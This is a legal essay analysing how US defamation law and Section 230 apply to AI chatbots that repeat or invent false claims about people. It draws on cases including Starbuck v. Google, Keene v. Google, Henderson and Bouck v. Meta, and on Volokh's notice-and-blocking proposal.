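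The security-software dispute concerned a different part of Section 230, so the parties had not briefed the question. In *Justice Thomas Writes a Misguided Anti-Section 230 Statement*, Goldman called Thomas's statement "procedurally troubling and substantively wrong". Thomas returned to the subject in a 2024 dissent in *Doe v. Snap, Inc*. Reid answered in *SCOTUS Passes on 230 Review in Doe v. Snap* that the statute protects platforms more than the First Amendment does, and that anyone who dislikes the result should ask Congress to amend the law.

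The Court had another opportunity in 2026, when two plaintiffs sought to sue X Corp. over child sexual abuse material that Twitter had allegedly left online. *Hawley Urges Supreme Court to Hear Section 230 Case* (2026), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, complained that the lower court had granted immunity even though the platform knew about the material. X Corp.'s *Brief in Opposition* (2026) defended the prevailing reading as the "longstanding consensus interpretation". The Court declined the case on 18 May, according to *High Court Won't Review Ruling Finding X Immune Under CDA* (Mealey's, 2026). The refusal does not endorse the ruling below, but it leaves *Zeran* in place.

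This leaves AI providers little room to be distributors in the United States. If a provider persuades a court that its system merely passed on a reviewer's words, it has probably also shown that the information came from someone else, and under *Zeran* it would owe Moran nothing, even after a complaint. If the court decides that the words are the provider's own, the provider is a publisher. A distributor category would matter only if the Supreme Court adopted Thomas's view or Congress changed the law. Notice can still be evidence of fault against a publisher, and Bloomberg Government lists failure to correct an output after notice among the things courts may ask about.

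### Is a model more like a bookshop or an author?

The best argument for treating a provider as a distributor comes from *Smith*. Nobody at the company reads a chatbot's answer before the user does, and no staff could read them all. A provider that was liable for false statements before it had notice of them might stop its chatbot from discussing living people at all, and users would lose true answers as well as false ones.

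In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Eugene Volokh uses the bookshop comparison to answer the argument that an AI company communicates nothing because no employee wrote the words. No employee of a bookshop wrote the books either, yet the shop is liable once it knows about a libel. Many courts treat property owners the same way. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California tavern faced liability because its bartender had heard about a libel on the restroom wall and had not removed it. An Ohio court rejected liability in a similar case in 1970. Volokh concludes that AI companies should be at least as liable as bookshops, and sometimes more so, because they create the programs that produce the falsehoods.

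But section 581 covers someone who *only* delivers or transmits, and a model usually does more than that. The summary "Moran has a fraud conviction" turns a reviewer's accusation into a statement of fact, much as a bookseller would by crossing out "allegedly" in every copy, and that bookseller would no longer be only a distributor. The system invented the prison sentence, so it was not passing on anyone else's words there. A Munich court has held that Google could not rely on notice-and-takedown procedures for its AI Overviews, according to Jetstream Security's *AI Advisory*.

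Even a provider that qualified as a distributor might have reason to know that an output was defamatory before anyone complained. It warns users that its system makes mistakes, so its position is a little like that of the shop with the scandalous author. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the court found that the company's general knowledge of its system's errors did not establish actual malice, but "reason to know" is a lower standard.

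The comparison with a bookshop seems right when the system quotes a review in full and credits its writer. It becomes less convincing the more the model changes the wording.

### Volokh's notice-and-blocking proposal

Volokh's proposal starts from a real example in which a chatbot made up a federal prosecution of a man he calls R.R., along with quotations attributed to publications that never printed them. Volokh thinks it highly unlikely that a company would know about such a falsehood when it designs the system. But R.R. can tell the company, and someone there can check the quotations with a news search.

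The employee would then add the false assertion to a table. Before the user sees an answer, separate software would compare it with the table and remove any match, so the company would not have to retrain the model. If the company did not act fairly promptly, its knowledge of the falsehood would amount to actual malice. Volokh would treat reasonable blocking measures as necessary and sufficient to avoid liability for knowing defamation.

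Volokh compares this with a reporter who phones R.R. before publishing and hears that the story is wrong. In *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court allowed a finding of actual malice where a newspaper had tapes that might have disproved its story but nobody had listened to them. A newspaper has to take the time to check such things, and Volokh sees no reason to excuse an AI company because checking is expensive.

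Volokh (2023), in *Large Libel Models?*, admits that the filter would miss some rewordings and block some harmless sentences. A determined user could probably get around it, but most people who ask about R.R. just want accurate information and will not try. If a company says that filtering is impossible or would need a huge number of moderators, Volokh would make the company prove it. He concedes that lay judges and juries may then have to evaluate complicated technical claims about which designs are feasible.

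Volokh is inclined to make an exception, especially important for echoes, under which a company need not investigate a disputed allegation if its program accurately reported it from a credible source. R.R.'s complaint is easy to check because the quotations do not exist anywhere, whereas the accusation against Moran appears in a customer's review. An anonymous customer is hardly a credible source, and a search of court records could settle whether there was a conviction. But if the review had said that Moran lied about the state of a roof, the provider would have only the customer's word against Moran's. The proposal therefore works better against claims the software invented than against claims it repeated.

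### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, complained to Google several times before suing it for defamation in October 2025. Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss on 24 July 2026.

Starbuck sued over 22 outputs from Google's AI tools, dated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Several said that women had accused him of sexual assault, four placed him at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and one described him shooting a man in the leg. Starbuck alleges in *Complaint* that all of this was false and that the tools cited news articles that did not exist. As far as the complaint shows, the tools invented these claims rather than repeating something a user had said.

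The first warnings concerned Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, which had linked Starbuck to a white supremacist. Starbuck posted about this on X in December 2023, tagging Google's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him and tried to help, but in February 2024 she emailed him that the attempt had failed and she had resigned. Starbuck posted again that month. His lawyers then wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025. Both letters came before all 22 outputs, the second by two days. Neither side gave the letters to the court, and Adams did not know which statements they identified.

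Google's spokesperson said the claims mostly dealt with Bard hallucinations that the company had addressed in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. But the Bard outputs matter only as evidence of what Google knew, since Starbuck did not sue over them.

To show publication, Starbuck relied partly on two people who had approached him about output they had received from Google's AI, and partly on a Gemini response saying it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck could not claim the software routinely produced falsehoods and also rely on this response. Adams replied that an allegation only has to be possible at this stage, and that Gemini might have tracked its users and counted correctly. The figure should carry little weight at trial unless Google's records support it, because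 a chatbot does not normally have access to usage logs and can make up a precise number.

Google relied heavily on *Walters*. Adams distinguished that case mainly because the Georgia court ruled after the parties had gathered evidence, including the warnings the user saw. Starbuck's complaint did not mention any warnings, and Adams refused to assume their content or who saw them. Delaware law also does not require proof that the reader believed the statement. In *Walters*, there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have expected the false output, while Starbuck alleged that he had told Google about the problem and that Google had done nothing.

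That last difference was central to actual malice. Both sides accepted for the purposes of the motion that Starbuck was a public figure, so he will eventually have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, and prove it about the people at Google responsible for the outputs, not the company in general. Adams said one way he might do so is to show that the letters identified the same falsehoods and reached the people who police the AI's output, and that those people could have acted but did nothing. Google argued that a letter to its legal department did not show what its engineers knew. Adams was not convinced that the legal department had no responsibility for the outputs, and noted that managing such tools is "certainly a team effort". Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem, but Adams found no binding authority that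 required this in a complaint.

The opinion leaves most of the larger questions open. Google assumed for this motion that an AI output can be defamatory, and Adams did not rule on that point. The opinion does not discuss Section 230 or decide whether Google was a publisher or a distributor. It also relies on Delaware's unusually low standard for complaints, which requires only that a claim be conceivable, while federal courts require it to be plausible. Google could still win on the same arguments once there is evidence about the letters and the warnings.

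### The same accusation in other words

A bookseller who receives a complaint about a libel on page 40 can take the book off the shelf. Starbuck's list shows that this is harder for a provider, because the false claim can change from one answer to the next. According to the complaint, Google's Gemma chatbot invented an accuser called Brittany McPhail on 21 August. Five days later, Gemini invented one called Heather Montgomery, with a different story, and on 1 October it invented an "Emily".

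A filter for the first accuser's name would have missed the other two. A filter for any sentence that mentions Starbuck and sexual assault would have caught all three, but it would also have blocked Gemma's 14 August correction, made after further questions, that nobody had accused him of sexual abuse. It might block an accurate account of his lawsuit too. A second language model can now check whether each answer asserts or denies the claim, which a word search can't do. This makes Volokh's proposal more practical than it was in 2023, though the check would add cost and still make mistakes.

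*Keene v. Google*, a federal case in Illinois, raises the same problem over a longer period. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, sued over statements in Google's AI Overviews. The judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026, and Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports the complaint's allegations, which Keene has yet to prove. In May 2025, Google stated that Keene was serving a life sentence. Keene complained that month, and Google privately apologised and blamed an unknown error. In June 2026, an AI Overview repeated the claim and named a town in North Carolina.

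That looks like the same claim in new words, and a complaint about the first version should count as notice of the second. Other outputs in 2026 called Keene a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Keene says he never sold guns and was never a kingpin. Google would not have learned from a complaint about a life sentence that either description was wrong, and "kingpin" is partly a matter of degree.

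It seems reasonable for a notice to cover a claim's meaning, however the system words it, but not every false thing the system might later generate about the same person. Repeated complaints could extend that coverage, because a company that has received five accurate complaints about invented crimes attributed to one person has some reason to expect the system to invent another. Adams let Starbuck rely on the old posts about Bard partly because Google had combined Bard with Gemini, which suggests that warnings about one version of a system may count as notice about its successor.

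### What a notice should contain, and what should follow

Copyright law already has a system of this kind. Section 230 does not cover copyright claims, and platforms can be liable for infringing material once they know about it, as Volokh explains in First Amendment Watch's *Eugene Volokh on Section 230, Generative AI and the First Amendment*. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a notice must identify the infringing material and help the service find it, usually with a web address. A chatbot's answer may have no address that anyone else can visit. A workable notice from Moran would therefore need:

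- the claim, described by its meaning, with at least one exact output as an example
- enough detail to tell this Lee Moran from others with the same name
- the product, the date and, if Moran has it, the question that produced the output
- a reason to think the claim false that the provider can check, such as a court-records search
- any source the system displayed, such as the customer's review.

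Moran may struggle to supply even this. A libel in a bookshop is on a public shelf, but a chatbot's answer usually appears in someone else's private conversation. A homeowner who reads it and hires another roofer has no reason to tell Moran why.

The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) proposes adding a notice requirement to Section 230. A provider would lose its protection only if several conditions were met. These include actual harm, a notice with enough context to verify that the statement was made up, and the provider's failure to remove, correct or mitigate the statement within a reasonable time, given its scale and what is technically feasible. The provider would not be liable if the user put the accusation in the prompt. That exception makes sense when the system quotes the user's accusation back to the same user. It makes less sense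 when a stranger asks "Is Moran a fraudster?" and the system answers "Yes", because the stranger was only asking.

How a provider complies should depend on where the claim came from. If it came from a stored review, the provider can remove the review from the material its system retrieves and generate a new summary. In this respect, an echo is easier to fix than an invention, which has no source to remove. For an invention, the provider would have to block the claim at output, test whether it returns by asking a range of ordinary questions about Moran, and repeat the test when it releases a new model.

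How quickly a provider must act after notice is unclear. *The Duty Not to Continue Distributing Your Own Libels* (Volokh, 2021) found that courts had not settled whether people who innocently post a libel must remove it once they learn that it is false. A chatbot's provider is in a weaker position than someone who leaves an old post online, because each answer is a new communication. The two days between Starbuck's second letter and the first output he sued over still prove little about Google's diligence, but the year between Keene's first complaint and the repeated claim of a life sentence is harder to explain.

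The court in *Zeran* worried that services would delete true statements to avoid trouble, and that worry applies here too. A roofer who really had a fraud conviction could send the same letter as Moran. Volokh's basic check would catch the lie if the provider searched the court records, but the provider might find it cheaper to block the claim. Copyright law gives uploaders a chance to object when their material is removed, and a customer could object in the same way if a provider removed their review. But a generated answer has no uploader to defend it, and the next homeowner would never know that the system had withheld a true warning.

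## Section 230: when information is still provided by someone else

Under *Zeran*, a letter like Moran's does not help against a provider that Section 230 protects. Google later won a case even though it had left a search result up after the man named in the result complained. A US court therefore has to decide who provided the information in an output before notice can matter.

### The text and its three elements

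Subsection (c)(1) of *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) bars courts from treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" that reaches people online.

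Richardson (2022), in *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data, L.P*, divides the defence into three elements, and the defendant has to establish all of them:

- The defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service.
- The plaintiff's claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of some information.
- Someone else provided that information.

The definition of an interactive computer service covers almost anything that lets multiple people access a server, including websites and search engines, so an online chatbot should qualify.

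The element about the plaintiff's claim requires the claim to blame the defendant for passing information to third parties and to depend on something improper in the content. Section 230 did not protect Amazon in a suit over a product that set a buyer's house on fire, because the plaintiff sued Amazon as the seller and did not complain about the wording of the listing. Moran's defamation claim clearly meets both requirements. An American plaintiff could try to avoid this element by arguing, as Ashley MacIsaac did in Canada, that the software was defectively designed. But Richardson looks at what the plaintiff must prove, whatever the claim is called, and a design claim that depends on a false statement may still treat the company as a publisher.

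Most disputes about echoes will therefore be about who provided the information. Hartz (2009), in *Federal Trade Commission v. Accusearch Inc*, notes that a single item of information may have several content providers, because the definition includes people who are only partly responsible. If the provider loses its protection, Moran could sue both the provider and the user.

Another definition in the statute may help AI companies. It covers makers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or translate it, so a company that summarises reviews can say that it digests them. But this definition only describes who may claim the protection, and software that digests a review can still add something the reviewer did not write.

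### Material contribution and neutral tools

The statute does not define "development". The leading attempt to define it came in a case against Roommates.com, a site that matched people who had a spare room with people who needed one. The site required every subscriber to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and to choose from menus what they would accept in a roommate on the same three points. Two fair housing groups sued, alleging illegal discrimination.

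Kozinski (2008), in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC*, analyzed each feature of the website separately. The company had written the questions, so Section 230 did not cover them. It had also helped to develop the answers, because it required them and supplied the list of permitted choices. The company was also responsible for its search system, which used those answers to hide listings from people. Section 230 did protect the company for a blank box headed "Additional Comments", where some subscribers wrote that they wanted only white roommates or no Muslims. The company had not asked for these comments and published them as written.

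Kozinski thought that the broadest reading of "development" could cover almost anything a website does, which would leave nothing of the protection. But if the word covered only material that a website wrote by itself, it would add nothing to "creation". The majority therefore read "development" as "materially contributing" to what is allegedly unlawful about the content, which lawyers call the material contribution test. In Kozinski's examples, a website keeps its protection when it corrects a user's spelling, removes obscenities or trims a message for length, provided the edits have nothing to do with the illegality. It loses that protection if it deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a piece of art.

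The opinion also relies on the idea of a neutral tool, roughly a feature that people can use lawfully or unlawfully and that does not push them toward unlawful use. An ordinary search engine is a neutral tool even when someone types "white roommate" into it. Goldman complains in *Roommates.com Infects the Tenth Circuit* that the court used the phrase five times without defining it. Judge McKeown, dissenting in part, objected that menus and search functions are how websites work, and that companies would no longer know where their immunity ended. Kozinski answered that close cases should be decided in the website's favor, since the statute is meant to spare companies the cost of litigation as well as damages.

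*Accusearch* applied similar reasoning to Abika.com, a website that sold records of other people's telephone calls from 2003 to 2006. Customers paid Accusearch, which ran the site, and Accusearch paid outside researchers to get the records. Accusearch argued that the telephone companies had created the information and that it had made nothing new. Judge Hartz replied that "develop" comes from an Old French word for unwrapping. He reasoned that Accusearch developed the records by exposing them to the public, just as a photographer develops an image that is already on the film.

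On its own, that reading would cover nearly every website, because websites make information available. Hartz limited it through the word "responsible". A service is responsible for offensive content only if it "specifically encourages development of what is offensive" about it. In his analogy, someone who builds a highway is not responsible for a bank robber's escape along it. Accusearch was responsible because it paid for the records knowing that the law protected them. Tymkovich (2009), in a concurring opinion in *Federal Trade Commission v. Accusearch Inc*, thought that the majority had unnecessarily broadened the meaning of both words. He would have decided the case on the ground that the government was suing over Accusearch's conduct, not the records' content.

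An older case that Hartz had to distinguish is a more useful comparison for echoes. AOL had bought share prices from a vendor and displayed some that were wrong. Section 230 protected AOL because it had asked for the prices but not the errors, and had even emailed the vendor to request corrections. A home-repairs website that invites reviews of Moran's work is in much the same position, because it has done nothing to encourage a lie about a conviction. That would probably remain true even if the form asked directly about dishonest tradespeople, since a customer could answer honestly.

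In *Jones v. Dirty World Entm't* (2014), the Sixth Circuit overturned a $338,000 jury award against the gossip website TheDirty.com and its operator, Nik Richie. Anonymous users had submitted crude posts about a schoolteacher, Sarah Jones. Richie chose which submissions to publish and added his own remarks. According to Proskauer's *Sixth Circuit Reinforces CDA Immunity, Reverses Lower Court* (2014), the trial court reasoned that Richie "adopted" or "ratified" the posts by commenting on them. The appeals court disagreed, because a comment made afterwards cannot make someone else's statement actionable. It also refused to treat encouragement as development, which is hard to reconcile with *Accusearch*.

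internetcases' *Sixth Circuit holds thedirty.com entitled to Section 230 immunity* quotes the court's version of the test. A material contribution means "being responsible for what makes the displayed content allegedly unlawful", and doing something necessary to display the content is not enough. As Holland & Knight's *Sixth Circuit Holds Website Cannot Be Liable for Postings, Reversing Lower Court* (2014) points out, Jones had not claimed that Richie's own remarks were defamatory. Had she done so, Section 230 would not have covered them. On this reasoning, a chatbot that quotes a user's accusation and adds "how awful" does not make its provider answerable for the accusation.

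### The newsletter editor in Batzel v. Smith

Unlike Richie, who published what people sent him more or less as it arrived, the editor in *Batzel v. Smith* (2003) changed the text. Smith emailed Cremers, who ran an email newsletter, and wrongly claimed that some artworks were stolen. Cremers made small changes to the message, added a short note at the top and sent it to his subscribers. The owner of the art sued.

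The Ninth Circuit held that Cremers had not developed the information. In the passage that Internet Library reproduces, the court gave two reasons. First, Congress wanted to protect people who edit what others post, a concern that arose from the *Prodigy* case. Second, because the statute rules out liability as a "publisher", it must protect ordinary publishing work, such as choosing among submissions and editing them while keeping their "basic form and message". Judge Gould disagreed. According to Stanford CIS (2003), he thought Congress meant to protect services that screen or remove material, but not editors who select and edit it before publication.

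The court sent the case back to decide whether Smith had meant the email to Cremers for publication, since it had come to a different address from the newsletter's. Information that someone sends privately is arguably not "provided" for use online. Kozinski later explained that an editor who publishes something nobody offered for publication has made the decision to publish it, and so has contributed materially to the harm.

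Unlike a customer who posts a review, a person who types an accusation against Moran into a private chat with a chatbot usually does not want other people to read it. If the provider's software then used that chat to answer a stranger, Moran could argue that the user had never provided the information for that purpose. The argument would not work everywhere. The California Court of Appeal (2010) declined to follow the Ninth Circuit's remarks about an "affirmative decision to publish", because the state's supreme court had already protected a website operator who chose to post someone else's article.

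### Search snippets, stars, map pins and rewritten records

Cremers's newsletter consisted mostly of Smith's words. Courts have since considered services whose output resembles their input less and less.

The smallest change was in *Colin O'Kroley v. Fastcase, Inc.* (Sutton, 2016). O'Kroley sued for $19.2 trillion after he searched for his own name on Google and found an entry in which the words "indecency with a child" came just before the name of a case he had been involved in. He had never been involved in an indecency case. A service that summarises Texas court decisions had listed his case directly after an unrelated one, and Google's preview joined the two with an ellipsis.

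Google had removed some spaces and changed the font, which Sutton regarded as traditional editing. O'Kroley's better argument was about the ellipsis, which seemed to connect him with the crime. Sutton answered that Google had not added the ellipsis, because it was already in the source's preview. This answer was enough to decide the case, but it suggests that the result might have been different if Google's software had picked out the two fragments and joined them. An AI summary that combines two people with the same surname, as MacIsaac says happened to him, does something similar.

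Star ratings are further from the original because they keep none of its words. *Douglas Kimzey v. Yelp! Inc* (McKeown, 2016) concerned Kimzey, a locksmith near Seattle, whose customer "Sarah K" had written an angry review and given him one star out of five. He argued that Yelp was the author of the rating because it had designed the star system, including the colour of the stars, and that it had turned the review into an advertisement by sending it to Google.

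McKeown, who had dissented in *Roommates.com*, now used the majority's test to protect the website. Yelp combined its users' ratings into a single figure, and the court could not see how that figure was "anything other than user-generated data". The stars did not make Sarah K's review more damaging. Sending the review to a search engine did not make it Yelp's content either, because distributing content is different from creating it. The court also doubted that a one-star rating could be defamatory, which limits how far the case can help protect AI summaries. An overall rating reports how customers voted and can be checked against the individual votes, whereas a sentence about a conviction makes a factual claim about the world.

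In *Marshall's Locksmith Service Inc. v. Google, LLC* (Garland, 2019), the output contained a detail that nobody had supplied. Fourteen locksmith companies complained that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were flooding search results with "scam" locksmiths who pretended to be local. Some of the scammers' websites gave an exact street address, often a false one, and the search engines marked it on a map. Others said only that the business served the Washington area and gave a phone number with the local 202 code. The search engines pinned these on the map too, at what the plaintiffs called arbitrary spots.

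The exact addresses were easy because a search engine that receives a phone's coordinates and shows them on a map has only changed the format, and Garland saw no difference in principle between coordinates and an address. The vaguer cases needed more explanation. Garland reasoned that they were protected too because the scammer's own information limited where the pin could go, the extra precision came from showing every result on a map, and the software was neutral, treating honest and dishonest locksmiths alike.

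Garland wrote in a footnote that the court was not holding that Section 230 protects everything derived from someone else's information, or deciding exactly when deriving becomes creating. At the hearing, the companies had suggested that they would be immune even if they made addresses up entirely. Garland rejected this "remarkable suggestion" because nobody else would have provided such an address. The invented prison sentence in (e) looks more like a made-up address than like a pin in roughly the right city.

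Neutrality is a weaker reason than it first appears when the output is a sentence. Suppose a summariser drops the word "alleges" from every review, whether the accusation is true or false. It treats all reviewers alike, as the map software treated all locksmiths alike, but it changes what they all said. How far the source limits the output seems a better test, because it at least requires a court to compare the two.

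*Henderson* is the only one of the four in which the service lost. Public Data collected criminal and other public records, put them in its own format and sold access to them, with about 50 million searches and reports a year. According to the complaint, it replaced details of criminal charges, including their outcomes, with its own short summaries. One plaintiff, Robert McBride, applied for a job that required a background check and did not get it. Public Data's report made it appear that he had been convicted of every offence listed, although prosecutors had dropped several of the charges.

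McBride sued under a federal law that requires credit and background-check companies to take care over accuracy. Richardson adopted the material contribution test and applied it to the allegations, which the court had to accept as true at that stage. According to those allegations, the records were accurate when Public Data received them and misleading when it sold them, so Public Data had itself contributed what was unlawful about them. The court in *Zeran* had listed altering content as a traditional function of a publisher, but Richardson took this to mean changes such as formatting, which would not include turning accurate records into misleading ones.

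In *Fourth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Zeran and Section 230* (2022), Goldman wrote that the opinion did "extensive damage" to the statute and seemed to overwrite core parts of *Zeran*. The criticism has some merit, since nearly all editing changes the substance a little, and companies will find it harder to get cases dismissed early if plaintiffs can point to any change. But under Richardson's opinion, a change of substance counts only if it makes the content unlawful. This is quite close to Kozinski's example of the missing "not" from 14 years earlier.

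### Does protection follow the meaning or the wording?

In these decisions, a service's protection seems to depend on whether the harmful part of the meaning was there before the service changed the text, not on how much it changed. A website can lose protection by deleting one word, yet keep it after replacing a street address with a picture of a map. On this view, an accurate paraphrase of a false review is still the reviewer's information, even if the software chose every word.

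None of the four cases decided this question. Google, Yelp and the map services kept roughly the same meaning but did not compose new sentences. Public Data wrote new summaries but allegedly changed the meaning. None of these defendants both wrote new sentences and kept the meaning, as a language model does when it accurately rewords an accusation.

Moran could argue that the wording should matter too. The statute refers to "creation *or* development", and material contribution is a test for development. A company whose software composes a sentence may have created it, in which case the court need not ask what the software contributed to the sentence's unlawfulness. Richardson expressly left open whether Public Data had created its summaries as well as developed them. *Batzel*'s reference to keeping the "basic form and message" also helps Moran a little, because a full paraphrase keeps the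 message but not the form.

The provider's best reply is that Section 230 refers to "information" rather than to particular sentences. An English translation of a Spanish review uses different words from the original, but most people would say it contains the same information. The statute also lists translation among the things covered software may do.

I think that reply would persuade many judges if the provider were always a company with a summarising tool, but the statute also protects users.

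A blogger could read an accusation in the comments, retell it as fact in their own post, and claim that the commenter provided the information. A court seems unlikely to accept this, because the blogger is now making the accusation rather than reporting it, even though its meaning hasn't changed. So a rule based only on meaning probably needs a qualification for outputs that no longer present the claim as someone else's.

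### Moran's accusation, quoted, attributed and bare

The quotation in (a) is the easiest case for the provider. The user supplied the accusation, and the system attributes it to the user and adds nothing that could harm Moran. The problem of the private message in *Batzel* hardly arises, because only the user who typed the accusation sees it. Section 230 should protect the provider whether a court looks at the meaning or the wording.

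In (c), the summary shown to other customers includes the statement "one reviewer alleges fraud". The reviewer posted the accusation for customers to read, and choosing to mention it is the kind of selection that *Batzel* protects. The reviewer wrote about a conviction, so the software did change the substance, but it made the accusation milder. Under *Henderson*, a change counts against the provider only if it helps make the content unlawful, and this one does not. The provider should therefore win unless the court decides that composing the sentence was itself creation. Its defense would be weaker if the summary said "several reviewers allege fraud", because the software would have added the extra accusers.

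The bare statement in (d), "Moran has a fraud conviction", is a much harder case. The provider can argue that the reviewer wrote almost exactly that and was the only source of the false part, the conviction. Moran can argue that customers read a review as one person's word and a summary as the website's, so removing "one reviewer alleges" changed the meaning of the accusation, as removing "not" changed the meaning in Kozinski's example.

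The comparison with deleting "not" is imperfect because the message in Kozinski's example was not defamatory until the website edited it, whereas the accusation against Moran was defamatory from the start. The republication rule works against the provider everywhere else but helps it here. If the summary would have been unlawful even with "one reviewer alleges," then omitting those words did not make it unlawful.

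Moran would answer that the omission still made the accusation more believable. Both Kozinski and McKeown asked whether a website had done anything to "enhance the defamatory sting" of a user's message, which suggests that making an unlawful statement worse can count against the website. But Kozinski also wanted close cases decided in the website's favour. Much may depend on what the reviewer wrote. If the review said "I heard that Moran has a conviction" and the summary left out "I heard that", the software presented a rumour as fact, and Moran's case would look much more like McBride's.

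## Section 230 applied to words and images rewritten by a model

Meta runs software that takes an advertiser's message and composes new sentences to go with it. None of the companies in those cases did this, although Public Data rewrote court records. In *Bouck v. Meta*, decided on 24 March 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court for the Northern District of California considered whether Section 230 protects Meta when the advertiser is a fraudster.

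### Meta's tools and the penny-stock scam

The plaintiffs were investors who said they lost more than $300 million on shares in China Liberal Education Holdings, a small Chinese company. Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram appeared to show financial celebrities, such as Kevin O'Leary of *Shark Tank*, promoting investment groups. Anyone who clicked went to a WhatsApp chat where scammers posing as advisers recommended the shares. According to a later order in the case, the Northern District of California's *Bouck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in eight days in January 2025 while the scammers' associates sold shares from a secret holding of 240 million. The next day the market learned of the holding, and the price fell to 15 cents.

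If the scammers had made the advertisements alone, Section 230 would normally have protected Meta. The plaintiffs argued that Meta had helped make them with three tools described in the March decision, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) quotes at length. Flexible Format selects images and chooses the layout. Dynamic Creative produces different combinations of an advertiser's pictures, text and buttons. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to vary the text, alter the images or add a button, such as one that takes the viewer to a WhatsApp group. According to the complaint, the scammers used these tools to run at least 86 versions of advertisements featuring Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America who had no apparent connection with them.

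Seeborg applied the material contribution test. The plaintiffs alleged that the advertisements were unlawful because they contained false statements, some of which Meta's software had written. He pointed to an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who told Advantage+ Creative to ask people if they were "interested in making 10% weekly returns". The software produced some advertisements with that phrase and others with language of its own, including "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and a promise of steady income from a "proven system". Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything objectionable. Seeborg accepted that the software would not have produced such language without the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

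This remark suggests that protection follows the wording of what a user supplied rather than its meaning, a question the older cases left open. But the software in the Reuters example did more than reword the journalist's question. The journalist had asked only about returns, and the software replied that a working method existed. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, on Goldman's blog, suggests reading the decision to mean that Section 230 does not cover anything new that a model writes but may still cover text that it copies verbatim. Even a faithful paraphrase might then lose protection, though Seeborg did not have to decide that.

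The experiment also shows only what the tool can do, not what it wrote for these scammers. The fake celebrity endorsements that drew people in may have been entirely the scammers' work. Meta's records of the prompts and outputs would probably settle the question, but nobody had produced them when Seeborg ruled.

Variant (b) of the Moran example, in which the system rewords a user's accusation and the user posts the result, is the closest to *Bouck*. If the software adds that Moran has cheated other customers, *Bouck* suggests that the provider created that accusation, even though the user prompted it and chose to post it. If the software only corrects the spelling and shortens the sentences, the falsehood is still the user's, and Kozinski's examples of harmless editing should outweigh *Bouck* in the provider's favor.

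### What a company knows when only its software has looked

Losing Section 230's protection does not make a company liable. The investors still had to show that Meta had broken a law, and one of their claims was that Meta had aided and abetted the fraud. In California, that claim requires showing that the defendant knew of the wrongdoing and substantially helped carry it out.

Meta replied that it relies heavily on automated systems to review advertisements and that these may miss violations. Seeborg called this answer "confounding", since Meta had chosen to give the job to software. He thought the advertisements were "facially ridiculous". One showed Subramanian offering free tips through something called "AI Investment", with daily returns three to four times the average annual return on US shares. If an advertisement like that passed Meta's review, he wrote, a jury could infer that Meta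 knew it was fraudulent. Meta might even have known earlier, when a scammer typed the request into Advantage+ Creative.

*Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) objects that this penalises Meta for having automated review instead of none, and that it treats general knowledge of scams as knowledge of a particular one. The *Zeran* court had a similar worry about services that looked for libels. The post on Goldman's blog complains that the judge dealt superficially with the hard question of when a machine "knows" something.

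In the defamation cases, courts have asked what people knew. In *Starbuck*, Judge Adams asked whether the warnings had reached the Google employees responsible for the outputs. If a prompt were enough to inform the company, a provider would have knowledge of every accusation typed into its chatbot. But Seeborg relied on advertisements that any reader could see were absurd, and the claim that a roofer has a fraud conviction is not absurd. The text of the accusation against Moran shows that someone has made it, but gives no reason by itself to think it false.

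### Suddeth, Forrest and Ryan

On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Northern District of California, 2026), a lawsuit over a very similar scam. The plaintiffs were financial professionals whose names scammers had used to promote other Chinese penny stocks. One advertisement had the name and photograph of John Suddeth, an investment professional in Florida, with quotations he had never given. The falsehoods were about these plaintiffs, so they resemble Moran more than the investors in *Bouck* do.

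In their complaint, however, they said that the scammers had made and uploaded the advertisements. They blamed Meta for using machine learning to show the advertisements to the people most likely to respond, and argued that amplifying a false message in this way amounted to developing it. Seeborg disagreed, reasoning that the scammers had chosen to impersonate Suddeth and that Meta's tools for distributing advertisements were "content neutral". He contrasted this with *Bouck*, where the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI had produced the final content. He gave Suddeth's side 21 days to amend the complaint.

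The two decisions are consistent, but they show how much depends on how the complaint is drafted. A lawyer for Moran would allege that the provider's software wrote the damaging sentence and say as little as possible about where the website displayed it. Some courts are also less willing to protect amplification under Section 230. Crowell's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's note, cites *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), in which the Third Circuit held that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child.

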